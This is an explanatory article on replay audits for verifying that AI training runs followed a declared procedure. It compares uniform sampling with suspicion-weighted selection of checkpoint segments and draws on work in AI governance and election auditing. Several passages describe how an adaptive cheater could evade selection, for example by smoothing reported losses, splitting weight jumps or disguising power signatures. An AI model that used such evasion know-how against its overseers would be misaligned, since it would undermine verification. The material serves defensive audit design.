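# Choosing which training segments to replay: uniform sampling versus suspicion-weighted selection

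## How a replay audit works and what the selection rule decides

At each step of training a neural network, a program feeds the network a batch of data, measures its error (the loss) and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce that error. A large model takes many thousands of these steps on expensive chips. Usually only the developer sees them happen, so everyone else has to rely on what the developer hands over. A finished model and a plausible loss curve are weak evidence of how the training was done. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that neither establishes that the developer followed the agreed procedure.

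In a replay audit, the developer saves copies of the full training state, called checkpoints, during training. A verifier later picks some of the segments between neighbouring checkpoints, reruns them with the recorded data and settings, and compares the results with the developer's records. Replaying every segment would take about as much compute as the original training, so the verifier needs a rule for choosing a few. The rule can draw segments at random, favour the ones that look odd, or combine both approaches. Even a rule that works well against careless forgers may work poorly if the forger has read it.

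Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning*, partly for ownership disputes. If someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, the real owner can produce the training record, while the thief has only the final weights and would have to forge a record. The check could also help a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the client's data. The provider might skip updates, change the settings or invent records. Governments may one day want to check that large training runs obey a law or a treaty.

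### The audit in order

Xia and colleagues built a complete audit for outsourced fine-tuning. Before training starts, the client and provider fix the specification: the base model, the dataset, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales each correction. They publish a commitment to it, which is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from a file so that any later change to the file would give a different string. During training, the provider fingerprints a record of every step and saves a checkpoint every few steps.

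Along with the weights, a checkpoint has to save the state of the random number generator and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. It also has to save the running averages that the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into corrections, carries from one step to the next. Training depends on all of these, so if the provider leaves one out, an honest replay can diverge from the original run even though the saved weights look correct.

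When training ends, the provider seals the records by linking their fingerprints into a chain, so that changing any one fingerprint changes the last, and gives the result to the verifier. The verifier then selects which steps to check. For each selected step, the provider reveals the nearest earlier checkpoint and the data batches that follow it. The verifier checks these against the fingerprints, restores the checkpoint, reruns the steps and compares the outcome with the records.

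Xia and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false figure for the weight change at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier drew ten steps and accepted the first seven it checked. The eighth was step 35, where the recorded weight change was zero but the replay gave about 0.085, so the verifier rejected the record and stopped. By then it had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds. Training had taken 363 seconds, so on a run this short the audit took about 40% as long as the training. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two.

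The provider must seal its training records before anyone can know which segments the verifier will replay. A provider that knew in advance which 10 of 200 segments would be replayed could compute those ten properly and make up the other 190. If it learned the choice after training but before sealing, it could go back and repair the ten. To prevent both, Xia and colleagues' full protocol takes its randomness from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values at regular intervals, and uses the first value published after the seal. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for checking training by replay, also draws its audit sample only after the provider has fixed its evidence. *Training Witnesses* (2026) applies the same order to individual updates. The system commits the state before an update, then the state after it, and then decides at random whether to replay that update. This order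 stops the provider from changing its records to suit the draw, but it doesn't ensure that the records are true.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls replaying an entire training run unworkable. It would take as much computation as the original, and developers will not want to disclose their data, weights and settings. The result would also be hard to interpret, because hardware noise makes two runs of the same updates drift apart. Jia and colleagues measured this drift on a small image classifier, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, while repeating the whole run gave 0.955, so the honest copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Replaying short segments avoids most of these problems, but the verifier still needs either a tolerance for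 small mismatches or software that removes them.

A record is true only if every segment in it is true, meaning that each closing checkpoint follows from the opening one. One segment that does not reproduce therefore shows that the record is false, so Jia and colleagues' procedure fails the whole record at the first such segment. Ten passes show only that those ten segments agree with the record, and the rest of the history remains unchecked.

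A crude fabrication is easy to recognise once the verifier replays it, but the difficulty is selecting it for replay. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying deep-learning training, the test forger commits the same checkpoint as both the start and the end of every segment it never computed. Replaying such a segment changes the weights, so the result doesn't match the recorded end checkpoint and the segment fails if the verifier selects it.

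### What the rule controls

A training run has N segments, of which k are invalid, meaning that their recorded results do not follow from their recorded inputs. The verifier can replay s segments. It knows N and s but not k, and k can be much smaller than the number of segments affected by tampering. For example, if a developer tampers with the weights in segment 40 of 200 and then trains honestly from the altered state, k is 1, because every later segment inherits the alteration but still replays correctly from its own opening checkpoint.

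A selection rule sets each segment's inclusion probability, the chance that it will be replayed. With s fixed, these probabilities add up to s across all N segments, so a rule can raise some only by lowering others.

Under uniform selection every segment has the same inclusion probability, s/N. With 200 segments and ten replays that is 5%. The *SciCheck* verifier works this way, drawing a set number of distinct segments at random. A verifier can also make a separate random decision for each segment with the same odds every time, in which case s is an average and not a fixed number. (The chance of catching at least one of several invalid segments takes a formula, which the next section gives.)

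In suspicion-weighted selection, the verifier uses the records to compute a score for each segment, such as how far the weights moved or how sharply the loss changed, and gives higher-scoring segments a higher inclusion probability. Jia and colleagues' original rule is the extreme case. It always selects the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch (one full pass through the training data), so those segments have an inclusion probability of 1 and the others have 0. A less extreme version would give every segment some chance of selection while still favoring those with higher scores.

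A mixed rule splits the budget between the highest-scoring steps and a wider random draw. In Xia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter trial, the verifier ranked the 100 steps by score, drew eight of its ten targets at random from the top 15, and drew the other two at random from all the steps it had not yet picked. The inclusion probability was therefore about 54% for a step in the top 15 and about 2% for any other step, compared with 10% for every step under a uniform draw.

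### Careless and adaptive cheaters

A careless cheater forges a record without considering how the verifier will choose segments. The standard example is a record made by joining two unrelated runs. Someone who holds a stolen model trains it a little further to get a genuine record for the end of the history. They then briefly train a new network from random weights to get a genuine record for the beginning, and put it first. Every segment replays correctly except the one at the join, where the weights jump from one network to an unrelated one. Jia and colleagues built such records and found that the jump was much larger than any genuine update in them, so the one invalid segment is easy to spot among thousands of updates.

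An adaptive cheater knows the selection rule and shapes the records to avoid it. For example, a fine-tuning provider who knows that the verifier ranks steps by reported loss change and weight change can skip a few updates and report values near the middle of the run's range for those steps. Replaying any of them would still expose the fraud, but their scores give the verifier no reason to choose them. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that sealing the records does not solve this problem, because it fixes the ranking but the provider may have already smoothed the figures used to compute it. In their scheme, the provider does know the rule, because the parties register the scoring method, the size of the top group and the budget before training begins.

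### Government rules and treaties

Shavit's 2023 paper first proposed using replay to police large training runs, in a scheme modeled on nuclear inspections. Built-in software on AI chips occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory, and supply-chain tracking tells inspectors who owns which chips. Developers keep a transcript of each run (data, settings and checkpoints) and hand over its hashes in advance. For every fingerprint that inspectors find on a chip, the developer must supply a transcript that leads to it. The verifier then replays chosen segments, a method Shavit takes from Jia and colleagues, on a small, isolated cluster of chips that both sides trust.

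Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a developer who will break the rule only if they can still appear to comply. This developer is better equipped than the thief in an ownership dispute. They know the run's true history because they carried it out, and they may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than the training took.

Shavit's scheme uses random sampling to choose which chips to inspect. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 13,300 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run the size of Chinchilla, a language model that took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train. For a run some 220 times larger, 60 inspections would be enough. Shavit is less definite about which training segments to replay, noting that other researchers had already found forgeries that passed Jia and colleagues' procedure, and leaves a secure protocol as an open problem.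 Shavit does suggest that verifiers keep a secret stock of tests, since the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will run on it. Another suggestion is to look for rough checks that need little computation and could trigger more demanding ones where needed.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud later proposed "Proof-of-Training-Data", a family of protocols for showing a regulator what data produced a model. One of their tools has the developer commit to the random seed before training, which limits the developer's freedom to make up a training history that suits them.

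By 2026 some people were proposing agreements that would need checks of this kind. For instance, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The technical proposals mostly choose what to recompute at random. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Devices on the data centre's network record the traffic, the verifier receives only hashes, and the developer must later reveal whichever records the verifier draws. Cankaya's argument for sampling is that the verifier needs to catch a covert adversary only once. The paper also notes that a mismatch might come from a flipped bit or a software fault rather than fraud, which matters for any rule built on single failures.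 The two sides would need an agreed procedure for finding the cause.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, keep the random challenge but have the developer re-run the challenged step and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the step is correct and reveals nothing else about it. The auditor freezes the chain of commitments before opening the random seed. This scheme would avoid the need for computing infrastructure that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order" for ordinary replay between rival states.

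Replaying segments tests only the training a developer has declared, because a secret run gives the auditor no segments to select. Other parts of a scheme have to find secret runs. Shavit uses chip inspections, and Cankaya uses network devices that record what the hardware sent and received, whether or not the developer declared it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) similarly proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the developer can later show that the declared work accounts for it.

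Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also have the verifier re-run training between randomly sampled pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. But they warn that a random sample will probably miss records spliced together from different runs, because such records are wrong only at the rare points of transition. They think a more workable defence is to run tests that take little compute on every segment. One possible test they list checks that the size of the weight changes doesn't jump abruptly. Under this scheme, the replays stay random and a separate filter looks for oddities. A verifier who then uses part of the same replay budget on segments that fail the filter is using a mixed rule.

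## Uniform random selection and the guarantee it gives

The verifier numbers the segments from 1 to N and draws numbers uniformly at random from that range, ignoring repeats, until it has chosen s different segments to replay. This is called sampling without replacement. Every possible set of s segments is equally likely to be chosen, and the verifier never replays the same segment twice.

### The detection probability

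Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n, so that C(5, 2) is 10. The verifier's draw can come out in C(N, s) ways. It misses the fraud only if all s segments come from the N − k valid ones, which happens in C(N − k, s) of those ways. The chance of catching at least one invalid segment is therefore

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

With a single invalid segment, the chance of detection is s/N. With five among 200 and a budget of ten replays, the chance of missing all five is (190 × 189 × 188 × 187 × 186) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196), or 0.7717, so the chance of detection is 22.83%. Xia and colleagues use the same formula and give the same results for one, five and ten invalid segments. The last column of the table below shows how many replays the verifier would need for a 95% chance of detection.

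| Invalid segments among 200 | Chance that ten replays catch at least one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 190 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 90 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 51 |
| 20 | 66.02% | 27 |

Ten replays are much more likely to catch widespread fabrication than a single invalid segment. If a share f of the segments is invalid, each draw picks a valid one with probability at most 1 − f, so the chance that s replays miss every invalid segment is at most (1 − f)^s, regardless of the run's length. *SciCheck* points out that, by this bound, 29 replays give a 95% chance of catching a run with a tenth of its segments fabricated, whether it has 200 segments or 200,000. (For 200, the exact formula gives 27.) The chance of catching a single altered segment among N is s/N, which shrinks as the run grows. The *SciCheck* test runs had between 83 and about 660 segments, so ten replays would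 catch one altered segment 12% of the time in the shortest run and 1.5% of the time in the longest.

*SciCheck* also tested the bound experimentally. The forger trained small networks honestly for part of the run and faked the rest, and the verifier replayed ten segments. Under the bound, at most 35% of runs should pass when a tenth of the run is fake, 3% when three tenths is, and 0.1% when half is. The measured rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero. The 49% came from an image classifier, where 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of those, all ten draws missed the fake segments, which should happen in about 30% of runs but happened in 47%. A gap that large occurs by chance slightly more than once in a hundred times, so it was probably bad luck. The other run passed because a replay failed to expose a partly fake segment, a possibility the formula does not include.

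*OVIG* also uses the formula to calculate the risk of wrongly rejecting an honest developer's run. If hardware noise makes one in 200 honest segments fail replay, a verifier that replays ten uniformly drawn segments will wrongly reject the run about 5% of the time.

### Why no rule has a better worst case

Suppose the verifier has chosen, by any method, a set of s segments to replay from a run of N. The cheater can place k invalid segments in C(N, k) ways. The verifier misses all of them only when they lie among the N − s segments outside the set, which is true of C(N − s, k) placements. The set therefore misses a share C(N − s, k) / C(N, k) of all placements. This share depends on the size of the set but not on which segments it contains, so ten segments chosen for their unusual loss values miss exactly as many placements as the first ten in the run.

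A selection rule chooses a set of s segments to replay, possibly at random and with some sets more likely than others. Every set of size s misses the same share of placements, so every rule with budget s has the same detection probability averaged over all placements, however it chooses among the sets.

Under uniform selection, the detection probability is the same for every placement, because the formula contains only N, k and s. It must therefore equal the average. (Written out in factorials, both fractions come to (N − s)! (N − k)! / (N! (N − s − k)!).) Any other rule has the same average, so if it does better than uniform selection on some placements, it must do worse on others. A cheater who knows the rule will pick one of those, so no rule can beat uniform selection in the worst case.

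For example, suppose there are four segments, two of them invalid, and the verifier can replay two. A verifier who always replays segments 1 and 2 catches five of the six possible placements, an average of 5/6, and misses only the one where segments 3 and 4 are invalid. A cheater who knows this habit can use that placement and escape every time. A verifier who chooses the two segments uniformly at random catches each placement with probability 5/6.

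Weighting only shifts the chance of detection from some placements to others, and the shift can be large. In Xia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter trial, the low-scoring steps were only about a fifth as likely to be selected as they would have been under uniform selection.

The same counting argument applies to the cheater. If the cheater places the k invalid segments at random, the detection probability is the same whatever rule the verifier uses. Neither side can improve on random choice if the other is using it.

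Letting the number of replays vary slightly lowers the chance of catching an invalid segment. If the verifier selects each of 200 segments independently with probability 5%, it replays ten on average, and its chance of replaying at least one of five invalid segments is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.62%. The chance is 22.83% if it always replays exactly ten. The difference arises because each extra replay adds less than the one before, so the large draws don't fully make up for the small ones.

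The proof assumes that the verifier's choice of segments stays fixed when the invalid segments change position. For suspicion scores, this is reasonable if the cheater can move the fraud without changing the scores. The assumption fails for a careless cheater, whose fraud changes the scores and makes the verifier more likely to replay the invalid segments. For example, joining two unrelated runs causes a jump in the weights that reveals the one invalid segment, which a uniform draw would find with probability s/N. Uniform selection has the best worst case, but it may be far from the best rule against the cheaters a verifier actually meets.

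### What else the proof assumes

Because the proof only counts segments, it treats them all as taking the same compute to replay and being equally valuable to the cheater. It also assumes that replaying an invalid segment always exposes it.

The exceptional run in the *SciCheck* experiment violated the last of these assumptions. The verifier had drawn the segment in which honest training stopped. The forger had computed the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps properly, so the mismatch was only 0.58 of the distance the weights moved in the replay. The verifier accepted the segment because the mismatch was below its tolerance of 0.65, which it had set to allow for noisy hardware.

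The argument still holds if such misses are equally likely in every segment, because they lower every detection probability without making any segment safer for the cheater. For example, suppose ten of 200 segments are invalid and a replay exposes an invalid segment only half the time. Ten draws then catch at least one about 22% of the time, instead of 41%. But if the tolerance is looser in one part of the run, a cheater will put the fraud there, which gives the verifier a reason to replay that part more often.

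If the verifier draws individual steps, some checks can take more computation than others even when all the segments have the same length. With a checkpoint every five steps, as in Xia and colleagues' trial, checking a step means replaying one step if it comes just after a checkpoint and five if it comes just before the next.

The protection also depends on where the invalid step falls between checkpoints. If it comes just after a checkpoint, drawing any of the five steps exposes it, so k is effectively 5 and ten draws from 200 steps have a 22.83% chance of catching it. If it is the last of the five, only drawing that step exposes it, and the chance is 5%. A cheater who knows this will tamper with the last step. The verifier can remove this advantage by drawing whole segments and always replaying to the closing checkpoint.

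### Drawing by segment, by step or by compute

Segments can also differ in size, for example because the developer saves checkpoints at irregular intervals or enlarges the data batches halfway through. "Uniform" then has more than one meaning. The verifier can give every segment the same odds. It can pick a random training step and replay the segment containing it, so a segment with ten times as many steps is ten times as likely to be chosen in each draw. Or it can pick a random unit of computation, such as one chip-hour, and replay the segment that used it. The last two methods give the same odds unless some steps use more computation than others.

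The right way to weight the random draw depends on what the cheater stands to gain. If tampering with one segment is enough, for example to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), the segment's length doesn't matter and giving every segment an equal chance makes sense. If the cheater gains from each skipped update, a segment's chance of being drawn should be proportional to its number of steps. If the developer is skipping work to save money, the gain grows with the computation skipped, so the chance should be proportional to the segment's compute.

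Suppose a training run has 200 segments, of which 20 take ten units of compute each to replay and the other 180 take one unit each, for a total of 380. Replaying ten segments chosen uniformly at random takes 19 units on average. A developer who wants to skip a tenth of the computation can do so by skipping four of the ten-unit segments, and the verifier catches this only 18.7% of the time. If the verifier instead makes three draws with probability proportional to compute, replaying them takes about 17 units on average. Each draw has at least a 10% chance of landing on skipped work, however the developer spreads it, so the verifier catches the fraud at least 27.1% of the time.

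### Weighting by what a violation could be worth

Election auditors face a similar problem. Where there are both electronic tallies and paper ballots, they can recount the paper ballots in a sample of precincts and compare the results with the electronic tallies. Rivest (2007) proposed setting each precinct's probability of a recount according to its size. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2008) extended this approach in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*. For precincts of equal size, they use the detection formula above, with precincts in place of segments, and they show how misleading it can be when the sizes differ.

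Their example is a congressional district in Ohio with 640 precincts, the smallest with 132 votes and the largest with 1,637. They assume a winning margin of 1% and a fraudster who switches at most a fifth of the votes in any precinct. If all the precincts were of average size, the fraudster would have to corrupt 16 to change the result, and recounting 93 at random would give a 92% chance of catching at least one. But because the sizes vary, corrupting the seven largest is enough, and 93 random recounts have only a 67% chance of catching one of those. Raising that chance to 92% with uniform draws would require recounting 193 precincts, with about 95,000 votes. By making larger precincts more likely to be drawn, Aslam and colleagues reach 92% with about 92 precincts and 50,000 votes.

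One auditing method starts from a bound e for each precinct, the most that fraud there could shift the margin. Officials recount the precinct with probability 1 − exp(−e/w), where a smaller w means a stricter audit, so they skip it with probability exp(−e/w). Multiplying the skip probabilities of two precincts adds their values of e, so corrupting one large precinct carries the same risk of being caught as corrupting two smaller ones with the same total e. However the fraud is spread across precincts, officials catch a shift of M votes or more with probability at least 1 − exp(−M/w). In Ohio, the largest precinct has a 41% chance of a recount and the smallest has a 4% chance.

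For a training run, e would be the most a cheater could gain by making a segment invalid, and M the smallest total gain the verifier wants to be sure of catching. When e is the same for every segment, this kind of weighting reduces to uniform selection. Suppose the gain is saved computation and the run has 200 equal segments. If the verifier wants a 95% chance of catching anyone who skips a tenth of the work, the method gives each segment a 13.9% chance of being replayed. That is about 28 replays on average, close to the 27 in the table.

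The best weights do not always increase with the harm that corrupting an item could do. Aslam and colleagues give an example in which fraud in precincts A, B and C could shift the margin by at most 30, 20 and 10 votes respectively, and the fraudster needs to shift it by 30. The cheapest plan with a 95% chance of detection gives A and C each a 95% chance of being recounted and never recounts B, because corrupting B helps only if C is corrupted too. Finding such a plan requires considering every possible set of precincts, which is practical for at most about a dozen precincts.

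None of this depends on whether a precinct's results look odd. Officials know how many people voted there, and a fraudster who switches votes between candidates can't make a large precinct look small. Aslam and colleagues separately describe "history-dependent" audits, which favour precincts whose results clash with earlier elections. These audits weight precincts by suspicion, and a fraudster can try to avoid them by keeping the false results close to the old ones. In a training audit, both sides can fix the number of steps and the batch size in a specification beforehand, so a cheater can't manipulate weights based on those values but can manipulate weights based on reported loss changes.

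Weights can be safe even when they use figures the cheater controls. Aslam and colleagues point out that fraud in a precinct can never shift the margin by more than the precinct's total votes plus the winner's reported lead there. Inflating the reported lead raises this bound, and with it the odds of a recount. The test for any weight is whether the cheater can lower it without giving up some of the gain. A suspicion score fails this test because a developer can skip an update and keep the score low by reporting an ordinary loss for it.

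Weighting segments by stakes requires the verifier to guess what the cheater wants. In the run with 20 high-compute segments, three draws weighted by compute give a low-compute segment only a 0.8% chance of replay, compared with 5% under equal odds. This would help a developer who wants to slip one batch of forbidden data into a low-compute segment.

### Schemes that draw uniformly, and their reasons

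*VeriML* (2019) is a protocol for paying a cloud server to train simple models such as linear regressions. Proving every training iteration would take far too long, so the client picks iterations at random and asks the server for a cryptographic proof of each. Before the client picks, the server must hand over a fingerprint of the model's state after every iteration, and each proof has to match those fingerprints. Otherwise, a server asked about iteration 10,000 could prove some other computation instead.

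The *SciCheck* experiments give a different reason for sampling uniformly. The forger in these experiments filled the fake part of a run with statistics copied from the genuine part, plus a little noise. Given one such run and one honest run, three statistical detectors rated the forged run as more anomalous at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The detectors scored whole runs, so this result doesn't rule out a useful score for single segments, but it gave the designers no ranking of segments to use.

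Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, make the fullest case for uniform draws. They want to replace the wasteful puzzles that secure some blockchains with useful training jobs, which means paying strangers to train models and checking their work with little computation. They object to Jia and colleagues' rule of replaying the segments with the largest weight changes, because any fixed test of suspicion gives cheaters something to design around. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Their verifier therefore draws segments uniformly, without replacement, using secret randomness. They also fix the random seeds for training, so that a replay should match the original almost exactly and leave cheaters no useful tolerance to exploit.

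Random checks are meant to ensure that cheating never pays, even if some cheats go uncaught. A developer who honestly trains a share h of the segments pays that share of the training cost and passes s checks with probability at most h^s. Suppose the reward is twice the cost of training and there is no fine. An honest developer makes a profit equal to one training cost. A developer who does 90% of the work and faces ten checks gets the reward at most 35% of the time, so they spend 0.90 training costs for an expected reward of at most 0.70 and expect to lose at least 0.20. Even one check is enough on these terms, because the expected reward is then at most 2h and the cost is h, so the expected profit is at most h, which is largest when the developer does all the work.

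Competition makes this harder because a developer who skips work may finish first and win the reward. Zhao and colleagues prove that without a fine, it is enough for the number of checks to grow logarithmically with the number of segments, provided the reward is sufficiently large. With a fine comparable to the reward, a fixed number of checks is enough.

The verifiers are also strangers, and if nobody cheats, the easiest thing for them to do is approve every segment without checking it. To keep them working, the developer trains some randomly chosen segments with a different permitted seed, and verifiers earn a reward for each of these "flags" they find. However, a cheater can pass off an invalid segment as a flag, and a verifier who replays it will be fooled half the time. In tests on small image classifiers with a fifth of the segments flagged, each of five verifiers checked 50 of 1,000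 segments, and the system caught almost all partly faked runs. Checking took each verifier 6.1% of the training time rather than 5% because flags require extra work.

The economic argument covers only developers whose gain from cheating is the cost they save. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with another motive, such as sabotage, may be willing to risk the reward. For that case, they prove that a developer who cheats in more than (2N/s) × ln(1/ε) segments passes a verifier with probability at most ε. If the verifier checks s = 50 of N = 1,000 segments and ε is 5%, the threshold is about 120 segments, so nearly 12% of the run could be false without the guarantee applying. Although they reject suspicion as the sole basis for choosing segments, they suggest that verifiers also prioritize unexpectedly large weight changes to limit the damage those false segments could do. They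 leave the details and testing to later work.

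## Signals that make a segment look suspicious, and how often honest runs produce them

Suspicion-weighted selection relies on signals, which are measurements that tend to differ when a segment is invalid. Ordinary training accidents also change these measurements, so a signal helps only if fraud changes it more often than accidents do.

### Six signals and their innocent causes

The size of a segment's weight change is the distance between its opening and closing checkpoints, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. A join between two unrelated runs makes it jump, and undeclared data can too. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000, and secretly added data to one segment. An extra 50% of the same kind of text,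 or an extra 5% of computer code, made that segment's weight change stand out. But an honest record can also contain a jump. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open language models, and for five of them the second stage of training started from an average of the last few checkpoints of the first, so the weights changed without any training step.

A loss spike is a sharp, brief rise in the training loss. It could come from a join between runs at different stages, a batch of undeclared data or an invented figure in the log, but more often it comes from instability in honest training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) traces fast spikes to individual tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and their contexts, but skipping the batches that triggered the spikes only delayed the next one by a few steps. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system that changes the batch size during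 training, reports spikes when the size changes. The learning rate rises with the batch size, but the optimizer scales its updates by a running average of past gradients, which takes a few steps to adjust.

The gradient norm is the overall size of the correction computed from a batch, before the optimizer rescales it. Tampered gradients can raise or lower it, but so can an unusual batch. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained so that anyone could replay any step exactly. Its gradient norm had isolated peaks, which were consistent with batches containing a lot of repeated text. Under the training rules, a norm above 5 makes the optimizer skip five updates. This happened twice, so the honest record has ten steps without an update, and a developer who skipped work would also leave steps like these. A verifier who knows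 the rule can recompute the norm for the triggering batch to check whether the skip was legitimate.

A restart resumes training from the latest checkpoint, and a rollback resumes it from an earlier one. The usual causes are hardware failures and loss spikes, but a developer could use either to hide a substitution by abandoning a branch, editing the weights and presenting the result as a resumption. An honest restart starts from exactly the checkpoint the developer says it does, and the verifier can confirm this by comparing fingerprints. It may repeat some steps. Donaghy and colleagues restarted their run six times and used the repeated steps to validate each restart.

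The data position records how far the run has advanced through its data. A jump may mean that the developer left out batches or slipped in others, but it may also be a repair. *COPUS* reports that the engineers who trained Google's PaLM in 2022 hit about 20 loss spikes and each time went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that triggered the spike. Planned increases in batch size also change how far each step advances. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system at Meta that keeps training when a group of servers fails, so some steps use less data than others.

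An unscheduled change in the learning rate can look suspicious. Xia and colleagues used a fourfold increase as one of their test frauds, and Choi and colleagues warn that a cheater could secretly lower the rate to shrink a suspiciously large weight change. But honest engineers also change the rate, as those who trained Meta's OPT-175B in 2022 did when they lowered it before restarting after an instability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that automatically responds to a spike with a short rollback, then trains for a while with a different method of routing data through the model. If the record leaves out the switch in method, a replay of an honest run may fail.

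One planned event can trigger several signals at once. Between the two phases of the largest *K2-Horizon* model's main training, its developers switched to a new data mixture, discarded the optimizer state and raised the learning rate again from near zero over 1,000 steps. The average loss rose from 0.88 at the end of the first phase to 1.10 at the start of the second, partly because the data had changed.

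### Who controls the figures

The developer reports the loss and gradient norm at each step, and a log of restarts. The verifier can't check these figures against the actual computation until it replays the step. The same is usually true of a single step's weight change, because the verifier doesn't have checkpoints from immediately before and after most steps.

Other figures come from the committed checkpoints. The verifier can subtract one checkpoint from the next to get the weight change for the whole segment, and can read the saved positions in the data and the learning-rate schedule. A developer can't report a small weight change between two checkpoints whose weights are far apart, but they can choose the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues tested a forger who inserts evenly spaced, invented checkpoints between two distant ones, so that one large weight change becomes several small ones.

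Splitting a large jump into small ones makes the fraud easier to catch by uniform sampling, because every small jump is itself an invalid segment. If the forger splits one jump into ten in a run of 200 segments, replaying ten segments chosen uniformly at random catches the fraud about 41% of the time instead of 5%. Undeclared data is easier to hide, because the forger can drop some of the declared data from the same segment, so that the model still trains on the right number of examples and the weight change looks normal.

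Only measurements taken outside the training system don't depend on what the developer reports. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes metering power at the rack or the building's supply. In each step of a large training run, the chips compute heavily and then pause to exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls about once a second. The detector tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms on 1% of the readings from a data centre that was only serving a model.

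Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective was to vary the work done per step by extreme amounts, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, runs disguised this way needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same loss. All the power data were simulated. Other work with a similar cycle also sets off the detector.

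The method is designed to find undeclared training, but a verifier could also compare the readings with the hours when the developer claims to have run each segment. A missing rhythm during segment 40 would be a good reason to replay that segment. If the rhythm is present, the verifier still learns nothing about the data or the learning rate, and the chips may have been training something else.

### Turning the signals into a score

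Xia and colleagues combine loss change and weight change into one score for each step. They measure how far each value lies from that signal's median over the run, and take the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives a scale that equals the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. They divide each value's distance from the median by this scale and add up the results for the different signals:

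score of step i = sum over signals of |value at i − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

In this invented series of nine steps, the developer skipped the update at step 4, so the weight change there is zero. Step 6 has an honest loss spike that lasts one step. The loss change is the absolute difference from the previous step's loss, and it is set to zero for the first step.

| Step | Reported loss | Loss change | Score for loss change | Reported weight change | Score for weight change | Total |
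|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0 | 6.74 | 7.42 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2.73 | 0.30 | 18.89 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 19.56 |
| 7 | 2.42 | 0.31 | 19.56 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 20.23 |
| 8 | 2.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 2.37 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67 |

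The totals add the scores before rounding. The median loss change is 0.02 and the median distance from it is 0.01, so the scale is 0.0148. At step 7 the loss change is 0.29 above the median, for a score of 19.56. For the weight change, the median is 1.0 and the scale is 0.148.

The skipped update stands out, but the honest spike produces two higher scores, because the loss changes sharply both when it rises and when it falls. A verifier who replayed only the two highest-scoring steps would use both replays on the spike. If the developer had reported a weight change of 1.0 for step 4, that step's total would have been 0.67, the lowest in the table.

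Medians keep a few extreme values from distorting the scale. If the formula used the mean and standard deviation, the two large loss changes would raise both, and step 7 would score only 1.9 for its loss change. The formula also counts distance in either direction, whereas a rule that flagged only large weight changes would rank the skipped update last.

When more than half the values are identical, the median absolute deviation is zero, and Xia and colleagues divide by the full range of values instead, which can make a signal almost useless. The batches in *OPEN-1B* contained 768 sequences at first, 1,152 for most of the run and 2,304 at the end. Under this rule, each of the roughly 4,200 steps at the end would score 0.75 for its advance through the data, the same as a step in the middle that secretly skipped one batch. Comparing each advance with the declared schedule works better, because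 honest steps then score zero.

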